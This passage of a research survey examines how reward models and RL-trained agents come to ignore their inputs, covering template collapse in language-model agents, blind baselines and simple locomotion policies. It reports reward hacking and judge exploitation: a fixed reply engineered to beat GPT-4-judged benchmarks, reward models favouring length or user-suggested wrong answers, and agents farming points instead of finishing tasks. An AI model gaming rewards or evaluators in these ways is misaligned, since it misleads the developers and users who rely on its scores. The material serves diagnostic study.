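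Mao and colleagues tested a well-performing reward model by replacing the prompts for pairs of answers in its training data with random ones. The gaps between the two answers' scores stayed centred on their original values, which suggests that the gaps depended mostly on the answers alone. The test isn't conclusive, because a random prompt usually makes both answers irrelevant, and a judge who had read the prompt might still prefer the better-written answer.

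To separate the two parts, they look for the gap *g* that depends on the answers alone and satisfies

E_x[σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − g)] = ½,

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and the average is over prompts that could have led to those answers. Once *g* is subtracted, neither answer has an advantage until the prompt is known. They then train first on pairs where *g* is small or favours the losing answer, so that the model can't get by on a preference it already has.

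In one test, where the longer answer won in 80% of the training pairs, the method raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, from 50.6% to 55.8%. On ordinary preference data with an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 72% to 82%. Gains of that size suggest that standard training had left much to learn, although RewardBench doesn't directly measure how much of a score depends on the question.

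In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared deleting the question from a reward model's input with replacing it. A small language model solved 24.8% of maths problems on its own, and 35.2% when the reward model picked the best of eight attempts. When the reward model saw no question, accuracy was still 32.2%, preserving about 71% of the improvement. When it saw the wrong question, accuracy fell to 24.0%, slightly below the language model's score on its own.

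The reward model therefore used the question when it was present. Deleting the question had little effect because a worked solution usually repeats the question's numbers and goal. A researcher who ran only the deletion test could have wrongly concluded that the model did not use the question.

Other tests show that current reward models respond to the prompt, though sometimes to the wrong part of it. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could judge correctly and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models then preferred that answer in 24% to 63% of cases. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a widely used reward model gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt described the user as white or male. It also gave a bonus to answers written for the particular version of the prompt it was scoring. That bonus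 can affect RLHF because it changes which answer scores highest.

*RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models follow a stated preference. Each set has four answers in different styles and four prompts, each asking for one of those styles. A model that ignored the prompt would rank the answers the same way every time, so it would pick the right one for only one prompt in four and get half of the pairwise comparisons right. Three recent reward models scored between 65% and 70%, so they must use the prompt but often fail to follow it.

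Two newer reward model designs try to make the score's dependence on answer length easier to control or inspect. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) adds a training term meant to tie the score to the intention behind the prompt. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) computes the score from a small number of internal features that people can interpret, which could help a developer see whether an answer scored well for its relevance or its length.

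### One reply to every question

The extreme case is a policy that gives the same reply to every prompt. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted such a policy to three benchmarks judged by GPT-4. They had no access to the test questions. The table compares the policy's results with the best verified entries at the time.

| Benchmark | Fixed reply | Best verified entry |
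|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Correcting for length made the problem worse. Because the reply was short, the correction raised its win rate on AlpacaEval from 76.9% to 86.5%.

The researchers constructed this reply to exploit a weakness in the judge; it didn't come from training. Fixed replies that only claimed to be excellent won less than 1% of the time. The exploit's success shows that a reply can score well with this judge without answering any questions, but it isn't evidence that RLHF leads policies to produce such replies.

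A benchmark can catch a fixed reply by checking whether a model's answers differ between questions, but Zheng and colleagues warn that a cheater could use a language model to produce less obvious replies. In their tests of reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use another check, which is to score each answer again when it is paired with the wrong question. If the score doesn't fall, the judge is probably responding to something other than how well the answer fits the question. Tests that compare answers with a known solution avoid this weakness, but many open-ended questions have no known solution.

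### Less variety is not the same as a constant answer

RLHF makes language models' answers less varied. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF policies with models trained only to imitate example answers. The RLHF policies' answers to the same prompt were much more alike, but when one answer was taken from each of many prompts, they were less varied on only some measures.

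Only a loss of variety across different prompts could suggest that a policy is ignoring its input. A policy that gives the same correct answer every time it gets a question shows no variety on that prompt, but its answers depend completely on the question. Conversely, in *template collapse*, a model's reasoning varies between samples but no longer depends on the problem.

Kirk and colleagues found some similarity between answers to different prompts, which suggests that RLHF gives answers a common style. But they also found that RLHF policies performed better on unfamiliar prompts than the imitating models did, which would be hard to explain if the policies' answers no longer depended on the prompt.

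RLHF policies are far from constant. Even on WebGPT, where length explained nearly all of the reward gain, training changed the answers in a simple way, but the rule that produced them was still not simple. In one of Singhal and colleagues' multiple-choice examples, the model had to pick the mixture that a strong magnet would separate. Before RLHF, it chose paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then added several sentences explaining why a magnet wouldn't separate glass, cups, or sand and salt.

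## Language-model agents whose reasoning stops depending on the problem

A language-model *agent* acts over several turns. At each turn it reads what has happened so far, writes reasoning and chooses an action, such as a move in a puzzle or a web search. Developers can train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for completing the task. Wang and colleagues report in *RAGEN-2* that this training can cause template collapse, where the wording of the reasoning still varies but would suit any problem.

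One of their tasks is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets in a warehouse. It can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. An agent whose reasoning had collapsed might respond to every layout by writing, in slightly different words, that it should plan ahead and move the box closer to the target.

### What entropy can and can't detect

Developers usually watch the average reward and the entropy of the model's output during training. A sharp fall in entropy can mean that the policy has committed to one action too early. *Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in agents that simulate cyberattacks. These agents, which aren't language models, choose from a short list of actions, such as probing a machine or connecting to it with a stolen password.

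In a simulated network of 500 machines, an agent trained with PPO improved steadily for 18 episodes. Between episodes 19 and 25, its entropy fell almost to zero while the reward was still rising, and the reward dropped only afterwards. From episode 28 until training ended at episode 50, the agent's preferred action was always to connect to a Git server.

Monitoring entropy would have given a few episodes' warning. But entropy also falls when an agent correctly learns what to do, and Goel and colleagues don't report how often similar falls were harmless. Although entropy fell before reward did, that doesn't prove it caused the drop in reward.

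Entropy is less useful for detecting template collapse because it measures only how much the reasoning varies on the same problem. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish four regimes.

| | Reasoning depends on the problem | Reasoning doesn't depend on the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Varies between attempts | Diverse reasoning | Template collapse |
| Hardly varies between attempts | Compressed reasoning | Low-entropy collapse |

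The cyberattack agent seems to have ended in the equivalent of low-entropy collapse. Entropy distinguishes the two rows of the table but not the two columns, so a model could move from diverse reasoning to template collapse with no change in entropy. Checking the output's format doesn't help either, because some runs had almost perfect formatting while their reasoning had little connection to the problem.

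### Matching reasoning to its problem

If reasoning depends on the problem, it should be possible to work out which problem it came from. To test this, Wang and colleagues take a batch of *P* problems and the reasoning the model wrote for each, then compute the model's log-likelihood for each piece of reasoning given each problem in the batch. A piece of reasoning counts as a match if its own problem gives the highest value, and the share of matches is the *retrieval accuracy*.

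The table uses invented log-likelihoods for three problems. Values closer to zero mean a better fit.

| Reasoning written for | Healthy: after problem 1 | After 2 | After 3 | Collapsed: after problem 1 | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | −40 | −52 | −55 | −30.2 | −30.1 | −30.4 |
| Problem 2 | −50 | −41 | −49 | −30.5 | −30.3 | −30.6 |
| Problem 3 | −58 | −51 | −43 | −29.9 | −29.8 | −30.1 |

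In the healthy model, each piece of reasoning fits its own problem best, so the accuracy is 100%. In the collapsed model, every piece of reasoning fits problem 2 slightly better than the other problems, so only one of the three matches is right, the accuracy expected from guessing.

A second score also takes account of how much better the right problem fits. If L_j is the log-likelihood after problem *j*, the score for one piece of reasoning is

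L_own − log[(1/P) Σ_j exp(L_j)].

The first healthy row scores about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3, which is the highest possible value with three problems. The collapsed rows score 0.03, 0.16 and −0.17, averaging roughly zero. Wang and colleagues favour a version of the score that also divides by the length of the reasoning and rescales the result so that it fluctuates less during training.

Chance accuracy with P problems is 1/P, or 1.56% for 64. The main training runs used 8 problems at a time, so chance accuracy was 12.5%.

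High accuracy doesn't guarantee good reasoning. A model that copied out the problem and then wrote only boilerplate would still be easy to match. After the first turn, the context also includes the agent's earlier reasoning, so a match could come from the agent repeating its own phrases. Some versions of the score avoid this by using only the first turn.

### How well the scores track performance

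Wang and colleagues compared the scores with task success across runs that used different training penalties and filters. The best version of their score had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success. For entropy, the correlations were between −0.11 and −0.14.

This is modest evidence that the score is a better monitor than entropy. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, and with only 20, a correlation of 0.39 wouldn't be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Some runs also used the filter that the team designed to improve both input dependence and success. The filter could have produced much of the correlation, even if the score is little help in predicting which of two similar runs will do better. The entropy correlations are so close to zero that they barely support the paper's claim that entropy points in the wrong direction.

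A separate set of Sokoban runs shows how far success rate and retrieval accuracy can diverge. Each run trained only on puzzles that passed some filter, and the table gives both values at the point when the run's success rate was highest.

| Puzzles kept for training | Success | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 54% |
| Those making up 90% of the total reward variance | 38% | 84% |
| Those with at least a fifth of the highest reward variance | 45% | 36% |
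| Chosen by output length | 16% | 91% |

Retrieval accuracy was lowest in the most successful run and highest in the least successful one. Even the run without a filter had 54% accuracy at its best point, well above chance, so its reasoning still depended somewhat on the puzzle.

The timing is better evidence that the score is useful. In the run without filtering, retrieval accuracy fell well before success did, so it could have served as an early warning. But entropy also spiked in that run, so a developer watching for sharp rises in entropy as well as sharp falls might have noticed the trouble too.

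### Why the reasoning might lose touch with the problem

During training, the agent makes several attempts at each problem. If *A* is an attempt's reward minus the average for that problem, the part of the update that comes from the task is

g_task(x) = average of A ∇ log π(attempt | x).

When every attempt earns the same reward, *A* is zero and there is nothing to reinforce. More generally, Wang and colleagues use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that

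‖g_task(x)‖ ≤ √Var(R | x) × √(average of ‖∇ log π‖²),

where *R* is the reward. If an attempt earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, the first factor is 0.5 when the agent succeeds half the time and about 0.1 when it succeeds 99% of the time. It is also about 0.1 when the agent fails 99% of the time. The largest possible task gradient is therefore about five times smaller on problems that are very easy or very hard for the agent.

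The training objective also includes a KL penalty for departing from the starting model and an entropy bonus. Neither depends on the reward, so both keep changing the model when the task gradient is weak. Wang and colleagues argue that these terms act the same way on every problem and gradually erase differences in how the model reasons about different problems. They also prove that if a share α of the reasoning comes from a template that doesn't depend on the problem, the mutual information between problem and reasoning is at most (1 − α) times its original value.

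To test this, they sorted problems into six groups by reward variance and measured the gradients. The task gradient grew with the variance, while the gradient from the penalty and the bonus was about the same in every group. For the group with the lowest variance, the paper's text says that the task gradient nearly vanished, but a figure caption says that a substantial gradient remained and carried almost no useful signal. If the caption is right, sampling noise could be doing as much damage as the penalty and the bonus.

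They also trained four Sokoban agents, each on a different quarter of the puzzles ranked by reward variance. From the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, and the input-dependence score fell from 0.95 to 0.73. The choice of puzzles affected both, but this experiment doesn't show that the KL penalty or the entropy bonus was responsible.

The KL penalty is an unlikely cause of reasoning that stops depending on the problem. It pulls the reasoning for each problem back towards what the starting model would have written *for that problem*, and the starting model's reasoning depends on the problem. An appendix to the paper proves that a policy held close enough to the starting model must keep a similar amount of mutual information. In the experiments, runs with added KL regularisation kept their input dependence, while the plain run lost it.

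The runs with added entropy regularisation also kept their input dependence, although an entropy bonus is a more plausible cause in theory because it can add variety within each problem without adding differences between problems. A more direct test would train on low-variance problems with both terms switched off. If input dependence still fell, something else, such as noise, would have to be the cause.

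The bound also works differently for GRPO, which divides each *A* by the standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. Unless the rewards are identical, this cancels the shrinking factor, so the task gradient doesn't have to shrink. But the division also magnifies any random noise in the rewards, especially when their variance is low.

### Training on problems with mixed results

The remedy is to train mainly on problems where some attempts go much better than others. After each round of attempts, Wang and colleagues rank the problems by reward variance and keep the top ones that together account for 90% of the total variance. In one Sokoban experiment, this kept an average of 3.2 puzzles out of 8. Dropping problems with no variance was already common, as *ReNCE* (2026) notes, but this filter also removes those with little variance.

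The table gives each run's highest success rate without and with the filter. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a slippery grid without falling into holes. MetaMathQA consists of maths questions, and in Countdown the agent combines given numbers to reach a target.

| Model and algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% | 92.6% → 93.2% | 97.9% → 97.9% |
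| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 12.1% → 21.1% | 70.9% → 67.9% | 91.2% → 92.4% | 95.7% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dr. GRPO | 12.1% → 11.7% | 23.2% → 23.8% | 91.2% → 92.6% | 96.5% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, PPO | 3.3% → 26.2% | 19.5% → 19.5% | 10.0% → 9.8% | 23.0% → 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 42.4% → 47.3% | 85.0% → 84.4% | 84.0% → 95.7% | 97.7% → 98.0% |

Across all 40 comparisons, which include other models and algorithms, the filter raised the peak in 30, lowered it in 8 and made no difference in 2. Many of the changes are too small to mean much with 512 test problems. The abstract also reports gains in web navigation and code execution, but the paper's tables don't include scores for those tasks.

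Most of the gains from filtering on Sokoban are large, and they recur in several experiments, but the results vary widely. With the same 3-billion-parameter model and the same 90% rule, peak success in filtered runs ranged from 11.7%, with Dr. GRPO, to 38%. Part of the gain may also be available without a filter. In one comparison, filtering raised success from 15.6% to 23.6% in the standard set-up, which made 16 attempts at each of 8 puzzles. Making one attempt at each of 128 puzzles, with no filter, also reached 23.6%.

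Another result does not fit the proposed cause well. When the team trained on only the half of the puzzles with the lowest reward variance, success peaked at 29%, compared with 44% for the highest-variance half and 17% for all the puzzles. If low-variance puzzles cause the harm, training on them alone should have done worse than training on all the puzzles.

Reward variance is also a poor guide when rewards depend on luck. As Wang and colleagues made FrozenLake more random, the filter's advantage shrank, and it disappeared when 80% or more of the movement was random. When all problems have similar variance, the filter has little basis for choosing among them, and in one such FrozenLake run with GRPO, it lowered success by 5 points.

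Filtering can also discard problems the agent still needs to learn from. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined the simpler rule of dropping a problem whenever all attempts at it earn the same reward. Over five training runs, the rule discarded hard but learnable problems 53% of the times they came up, compared with 21% for easy ones.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested how much the choice of problems matters, using 24 repeated runs of a small model. A filter that targeted problems the model would solve about half the time improved on training without a filter, but one that targeted problems it would solve a quarter of the time did not (−0.6 percentage points, confidence interval −1.5 to +0.3). This fits the idea that mixed results are useful for learning, since the variance of a right-or-wrong reward is highest at a 50% success rate, but the experiment didn't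 test whether the model's reasoning depends on the problem.

### Other explanations for collapse

Later work supports the claim that the KL penalty drives updates when rewards are equal, but not the claim that this erases input dependence. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model on 190 maths problems that it had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The task signal vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates. The paper concludes that such problems mainly keep the model near its starting point.

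Equal rewards can also cause a failure that entropy does reveal. In *CIGPO* (2026), an agent that answers questions by reading documents began to break the required format in every attempt. All the attempts then received the same penalty, so training could not favour better ones, and the output became garbled text with very high entropy. *CIGPO* remedied this by adding small rewards for finding useful evidence along the way, instead of filtering the problems.

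Li, Im and Li (2026) propose a different mechanism in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*. They trained agents on simulated household tasks and online shopping, and entropy repeatedly fell, shot up and subsided. Successful and failed attempts had very similar internal activations, so an update that made a failed attempt less likely also made successful ones less likely. The policy then spread its probability over worse attempts. As the attempts became more varied, this interference weakened and the agent recovered. The cycle restarted when its attempts grew similar again.

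During the spikes, the shopping agents more often chose product attributes that weren't on the page, which means they were failing to use the input. Entropy also rose visibly, much as it did in the unfiltered run that Wang and colleagues describe, so the two teams may have been seeing partly the same problem. Adding a training term that separates the activations of successful and failed attempts improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by about 3 points on each task and raised a Llama model's success rate from 0% to 79.7%.

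The KL penalty looks helpful in Sun and Kazakov's *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026). Their agents answered questions by looking up facts in a database. With one reward, training became unstable after about 150 steps, but a KL penalty five times as strong kept it stable beyond step 400. The benefit didn't increase steadily with the penalty's strength. With a different reward, training collapsed even though it began from the model that the stronger penalty had kept stable. Accuracy fell from 39.5% to zero within 50 steps, and the collapse recurred in all four repeated runs.

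*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) traces another kind of collapse to the special tokens that mark the parts of a tool call. Training favoured some of these tokens too strongly, which hid an ability the model still had. Training on worked examples before reinforcement learning stabilised one model, but another still collapsed occasionally. Both of these failures can happen without the reasoning becoming generic, so a drop in an agent's performance isn't enough to diagnose template collapse.

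### Similar reasoning, short reasoning and unused reasoning

The batch test is more informative when the problems in the batch call for different solutions. If two Sokoban puzzles both require pushing a box two squares to the right, a good agent may write nearly the same reasoning for both, which makes them hard to distinguish with the test.

Reasoning can also have a fixed form and still depend on the problem. *R³* (2026) compared a robot model's reasoning on 30 scenes at different stages of training. After training, the reasoning followed a rigid template every time, but its content still reflected the state of the scene.

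Reasoning became shorter in all eight of the training runs that Wang and colleagues plotted, and they treat this as another sign of template collapse. But one of those was a Sokoban run with their own filter, which is supposed to prevent the collapse. In *When Should Agents Think?* (2026), agents trained to reason only when it helped used 32% to 80% fewer reasoning tokens and did about as well on their tasks. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) found that reasoning shrank because the model improved faster without it. Reasoning can also get longer as an agent fails. In *C3* (2026), a shopping agent's success rate fell from 69.0% to 11.2% while its text per turn grew by 42%, because it often ran out of space before finishing its reasoning.

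The batch test covers the reasoning but not the action that follows. In Countdown, the unfiltered agent solved 97.9% of the problems. Each problem has its own numbers and target, so the agent's answers must have depended on the problem. This is possible even if its reasoning had become generic, because the model can read the numbers directly when it writes the answer. Conversely, an agent could write reasoning specific to each puzzle and then make the same move every time.

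Replacing the reasoning with text from another problem would show whether it affects the action. Comparing success with and without reasoning would then show whether the reasoning helps. Sun and Kazakov made a similar comparison for database lookups. One reward had taught their agent to make exactly one lookup per question, always of the only type that never comes back empty. The agent did no better with the database than without it (the difference was −0.4 percentage points), so the reward had encouraged lookups that didn't help.

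## When a simple policy points to a wrong incentive, and when it does not

In most of the cases so far, a policy scored well while following a simpler rule than its designers had assumed.

| Case | Input thought essential | Rule the policy followed | Test that exposed it | What the usual score had said | What made the rule sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent policies in seven Atari games | The screen | A long list of moves, with some unneeded branches | Deleting the branches | 21 out of 21 in Pong | The games were deterministic |
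| Pong with sticky actions | The ball | Line up with the opponent's paddle | Hiding or stopping the opponent | 16 to 17 out of 21 | The opponent's paddle follows the ball |
| Kangaroo | The joey | Stay and fight monkeys | Checking whether the agent finished the level | 13,525 points after long training | Fighting earned more points than the rescue |
| CoinRun | The coin | Run right | Moving the coin | Near-perfect completion of new levels | The coin was always at the far right |
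| Driving on nuScenes | The cameras | Mostly continue at the current speed | Blank images, false speeds, a planner without cameras | An average error of 0.37 m | Mostly straight roads, and scores that ignored curbs |
| Robot arms on LIBERO-Object | The instruction | Fetch the scene's usual object | Asking for a different object | Success above 95% | Each scene came with one instruction |
| Chatbots trained on WebGPT preferences | The quality of the answer | Write more | Comparing answers of equal length | Higher reward and a 58% win rate | The reward model scored long answers higher |
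| Sokoban agents | The puzzle, as a basis for reasoning | Write reasoning that suits many puzzles | Matching reasoning to puzzles | Varied, well-formatted reasoning | Disputed, but probably a weak training signal |

The last column varies so much that finding a simple policy doesn't reveal what went wrong, or whether anything did.

### From a simple rule to a wrong incentive

The argument that a simple policy reveals a misspecified incentive needs three premises:

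1. The policy ignores some input, or could ignore it without losing score.
2. No policy that used the input would score clearly higher under the same incentive.
3. The behaviour the designers wanted requires the input.

If all three hold, a policy can satisfy the incentive without the behaviour the designers wanted, which is the definition of a misspecified incentive.

Premise 1 can be true of one policy and false of another in the same setting. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested robot policies in scenes whose layout had identified the task in training, but swapped the instruction for one requesting a different task. One policy never did the newly requested task, while π0.5 did it in 28% of the same episodes and completed neither task in 42%. So π0.5 did not ignore the instruction, though it usually failed to follow it.

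Premise 2 fails in Freeway, where agents that react to the traffic outscore one that always presses Up.

Premise 3 fails when the designers were wrong about what the task needs. In *Blind Precise Assembly*, Bronars, Park and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms to insert pegs, mesh gears and thread nuts without a camera or force sensor. The policies received only 0.6 seconds of joint and gripper motion and their own previous actions. They almost always succeeded on parts like those in training, as did policies with a wrist camera and the same reward. The peg policy also worked in 173 of 237 trials on a real arm. The blind policies achieved the goal of assembling the parts, although someone might reasonably have assumed that a robot must see a hole to fit a peg into it.

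These policies couldn't see, but they used feedback from joint sensing to guide the insertion. The peg policy moved a median of 37 mm before the peg was in place, compared with 95 mm for a scripted spiral search. The policy with a camera was even faster, so vision might matter if the reward depended more on speed. That policy received only images, so the experiment doesn't show what a camera would add to joint sensing.

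A wrong incentive doesn't necessarily produce a simple policy. In Kangaroo, the incentive was wrong, but nothing suggests that the agents ignored an input they needed to earn points.

### What a blind baseline decides

A blind baseline trained under the same incentive is the best check on premise 2. *Mid-Level Visual Representations Improve Generalization and Sample Efficiency for Learning Visuomotor Policies* (2018) gives the example of a robot in a narrow, straight corridor that leads to its target. The robot should do about as well blind as sighted, because it has few choices to make in the corridor.

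The quantity of interest is

value of an input = best score with it − best score without it.

This can't be negative, because a policy that has the input is free to ignore it. A policy that does ignore it is in effect a blind policy already, so its own score can't show what the input is worth. The blind baseline has to be compared with the best policy that has the input, which may not be the policy under suspicion. The rule is then:

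- If the blind baseline matches the best full policy, the incentive did not require the input, at least for scores up to that level.
- If the blind baseline scores clearly worse and the policy under suspicion still ignores the input, training failed.

*Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands* (2022) reports a clearly worse baseline, a robot arm policy without images that did not approach full success on any of six simulated tasks. In one task, the goal was randomly to the left or right of the gripper, and the policy learned to always reach to the same side. If a policy with a camera had done the same, its training would have been at fault.

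Removing an input from a finished policy is no substitute for training a policy without it, because the finished policy may fail even when the task doesn't require that input. The policy that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions succeeded 99.6% of the time on LIBERO-Object, which is enough to show that the suite can be solved without language. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead tested a finished robot policy, π0, which has a different design. When every LIBERO instruction was replaced with a generic command such as "do something", π0 succeeded 43.4% of the time on the same suite.

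Blind baselines can mislead too. Bronars and colleagues helped theirs learn by training it to predict contact between the parts, using labels from the simulator. Without that help, a blind policy might have learned too slowly and made vision look necessary. A blind policy may also match a sighted one only because the visual input was poor. In *ManiFeel* (2025), policies with a camera did about as well on two tasks as policies with only the gripper's position and orientation, but the camera's view was mostly blocked in both tasks.

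Applied to the earlier cases, the rule gives these verdicts:

- In deterministic Atari games, a fixed list of moves can reproduce any score, so the incentive never required the screen.
- In Freeway, the reward favoured watching the traffic, so training failed.
- In Pong, agents that couldn't see the opponent scored as well as those that followed it, so the reward did not favour watching the ball over watching the paddle.
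- In Kangaroo, a blind baseline wouldn't help, because the problem was what earned points.
- In CoinRun's original levels, running right was enough to reach the coin, so the incentive did not require seeing it.
- On nuScenes, the usual scores did not require vision, whereas on NAVSIM a planner without cameras scored far below the best.
- LIBERO-Object did not require language, but LIBERO-Goal did, since the policy trained without instructions usually failed there.
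- On WebGPT, a reward that only counted tokens did nearly as well as the learned one, so the learned reward's reading of the answers added little to the win rate.
- In Sokoban, the evidence is indirect, but choosing better training puzzles often raised success under the same reward, which suggests that training had failed.

### Walking robots that need less than expected

The main counterexample to the argument comes from simulated robots that earn reward mostly for moving forward. Researchers usually trained multi-layer neural networks for these tasks, which run in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, tried a linear policy instead,

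a = W s + b,

where *s* is the list of sensor readings, *a* is the list of motor torques, and training sets the weights *W* and *b*. They also tried passing the readings through random sine functions first and training only the layer after them. The table compares both, with exploration noise switched off, with published scores for neural networks.

| Robot | Linear policy | Random sine functions | Neural network |
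|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The linear policy outscored the neural network on the swimmer and came within 14% of the network's score on the other robots. This shows that a linear policy can reach these scores, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the policy's form, because the networks were trained with a different algorithm.

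In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained linear policies with an even simpler method. They nudged all the weights in a random direction, ran the robot, nudged them the opposite way, ran it again, and moved the weights towards the better result. Their best humanoid policies averaged over 11,500 points, the highest reward anyone had reported. But across 100 random seeds, training worked about 70% of the time for most robots and only 20% for the walker. Some humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

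A linear policy is simple, but it still responds to its sensors. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, removed the sensors from the policy altogether. Each joint follows a fixed rhythm,

qᵢ(t) = aᵢ sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ,

where qᵢ is the position the joint should take at time *t*. The phase θᵢ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative. A search procedure chooses the amplitudes, offsets, phase shifts and two speeds, which come to about a dozen numbers. The researchers compared these oscillators with three deep learning algorithms (SAC, PPO and DDPG) and with Mania and colleagues' linear policies.

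| Robot | SAC | PPO | DDPG | Linear | Oscillators | Oscillators, triple the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 265 | 1,241 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| Half-cheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 2,195 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 2,538 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 25 | 267 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker | 3,192 | 1,817 | 563 | 444 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

(The paper gives PPO identical scores and margins of error for the hopper and the walker, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake.)

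The oscillators scored best on the swimmer and were competitive with PPO overall, but SAC did much better on the other four robots. SAC's sensors or its far more flexible policy may explain that gap. The oscillators also benefited from a standard controller that used each joint's actual position and speed to turn their target positions into torques. Raffin and colleagues treat this controller as part of the robot. A closer blind baseline would be SAC trained with a clock in place of its sensors.

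Noise or a fault in one sensor quickly lowered SAC's score but had no effect on the oscillators. SAC trained with noise on that sensor learned to ignore the sensor and was much less affected, so the ordinary SAC policy depended on it needlessly. Random pushes did hurt the oscillators' performance, because they could not react to them.

But having sensors didn't guarantee recovery either. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that a small push could make their walker fall, and that it couldn't get up. They blamed the training, in which every attempt began in nearly the same upright pose. When they started some attempts with the robot lying on the ground and adjusted the reward to match, the robots learned to get up and withstood pushes better, although training included no pushes. The linear walker also learned to get up, but its gait was less efficient. A policy with 500 random sine functions scored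 best on this harder task, just ahead of a neural network.

Raffin and colleagues also tested a real, cat-sized four-legged robot. In simulation, SAC reached 0.81 m/s and the oscillators 0.55 m/s. On the real robot, SAC reached only 0.04 m/s because its rapid, jerky commands did not transfer, while the oscillators reached 0.36 m/s, the fastest walk recorded for that robot. The researchers had deliberately left out randomised training and special reward terms, which might have helped SAC.

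The designers may have been wrong about the task. Walking forward on flat ground is rhythmic, and a good rhythm may need little correction. The oscillators made the robot move forward, which is what the reward was for. Their success on the real robot supports this explanation, because it can't be a quirk of the simulator.

Alternatively, the benchmark may have been too easy. Recht argues in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that these tasks seem to have more to do with exploiting approximations in the simulator than with learning reasonable ways to walk. SAC's collapse on the real robot and the falls after small pushes both fit this view.

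The readings are compatible because they concern different goals. If the designer wanted a robot to cross a clear floor, the incentive was sound and the task was easier than the designer assumed. The incentive was misspecified if the robot was meant to learn to keep its balance, because the standard tasks rarely tested balance.

### Four causes and their repairs

When the reward encourages the wrong behaviour, as in Kangaroo, the fix is to change the reward. More training makes the problem worse because agents get better at earning points by fighting.

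When a simple policy results from failed optimisation, the training needs to change but the goal can stay the same. The simulated humanoid receives 5 points for every step it stays upright, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns nearly 5,000. Mania and colleagues' search tended to find policies that stood still, although walking could earn more than twice as much. When they removed the bonus during training and kept it for evaluation, the search found policies that walk. The Atari game Skiing has a similar problem. The agent loses a few points at each time step and learns only at the end how many gates it missed. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents trained on this reward did worse than random play. With extra rewards for speed and for approaching the flags, their agents reached human scores.

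Delfosse and colleagues used extra rewards in both Kangaroo and Skiing, so an improvement from such a reward doesn't identify the cause. Scoring the repaired policy on the original reward is more informative. A higher score means that the original training missed a better policy, while a lower score suggests that the original reward favoured something else. In Kangaroo, the repaired agents outscored agents trained for the same short time but not those trained ten times as long, so the result depended on the amount of training.

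Training data with redundant cues needs examples in which the cues disagree, such as CoinRun levels with the coin moved. How much these examples help depends on where they appear. Xie and Alanwar trained one robot policy on two kinds of scene together. It followed a swapped instruction 98% of the time in scenes where only the instruction identified the task, but never in scenes whose layout identified the task, so learning to follow instructions in one kind of scene didn't carry over to the other. Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels helped much more broadly, perhaps because the levels look alike and the agent can't tell in which ones running right will work.

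Knowing that two cues are redundant also doesn't tell us which one a policy will ignore. Xie and Alanwar added a visual tag that identified the task to every training image, but the policy never learned to use it because it could already fit the data using the instruction.

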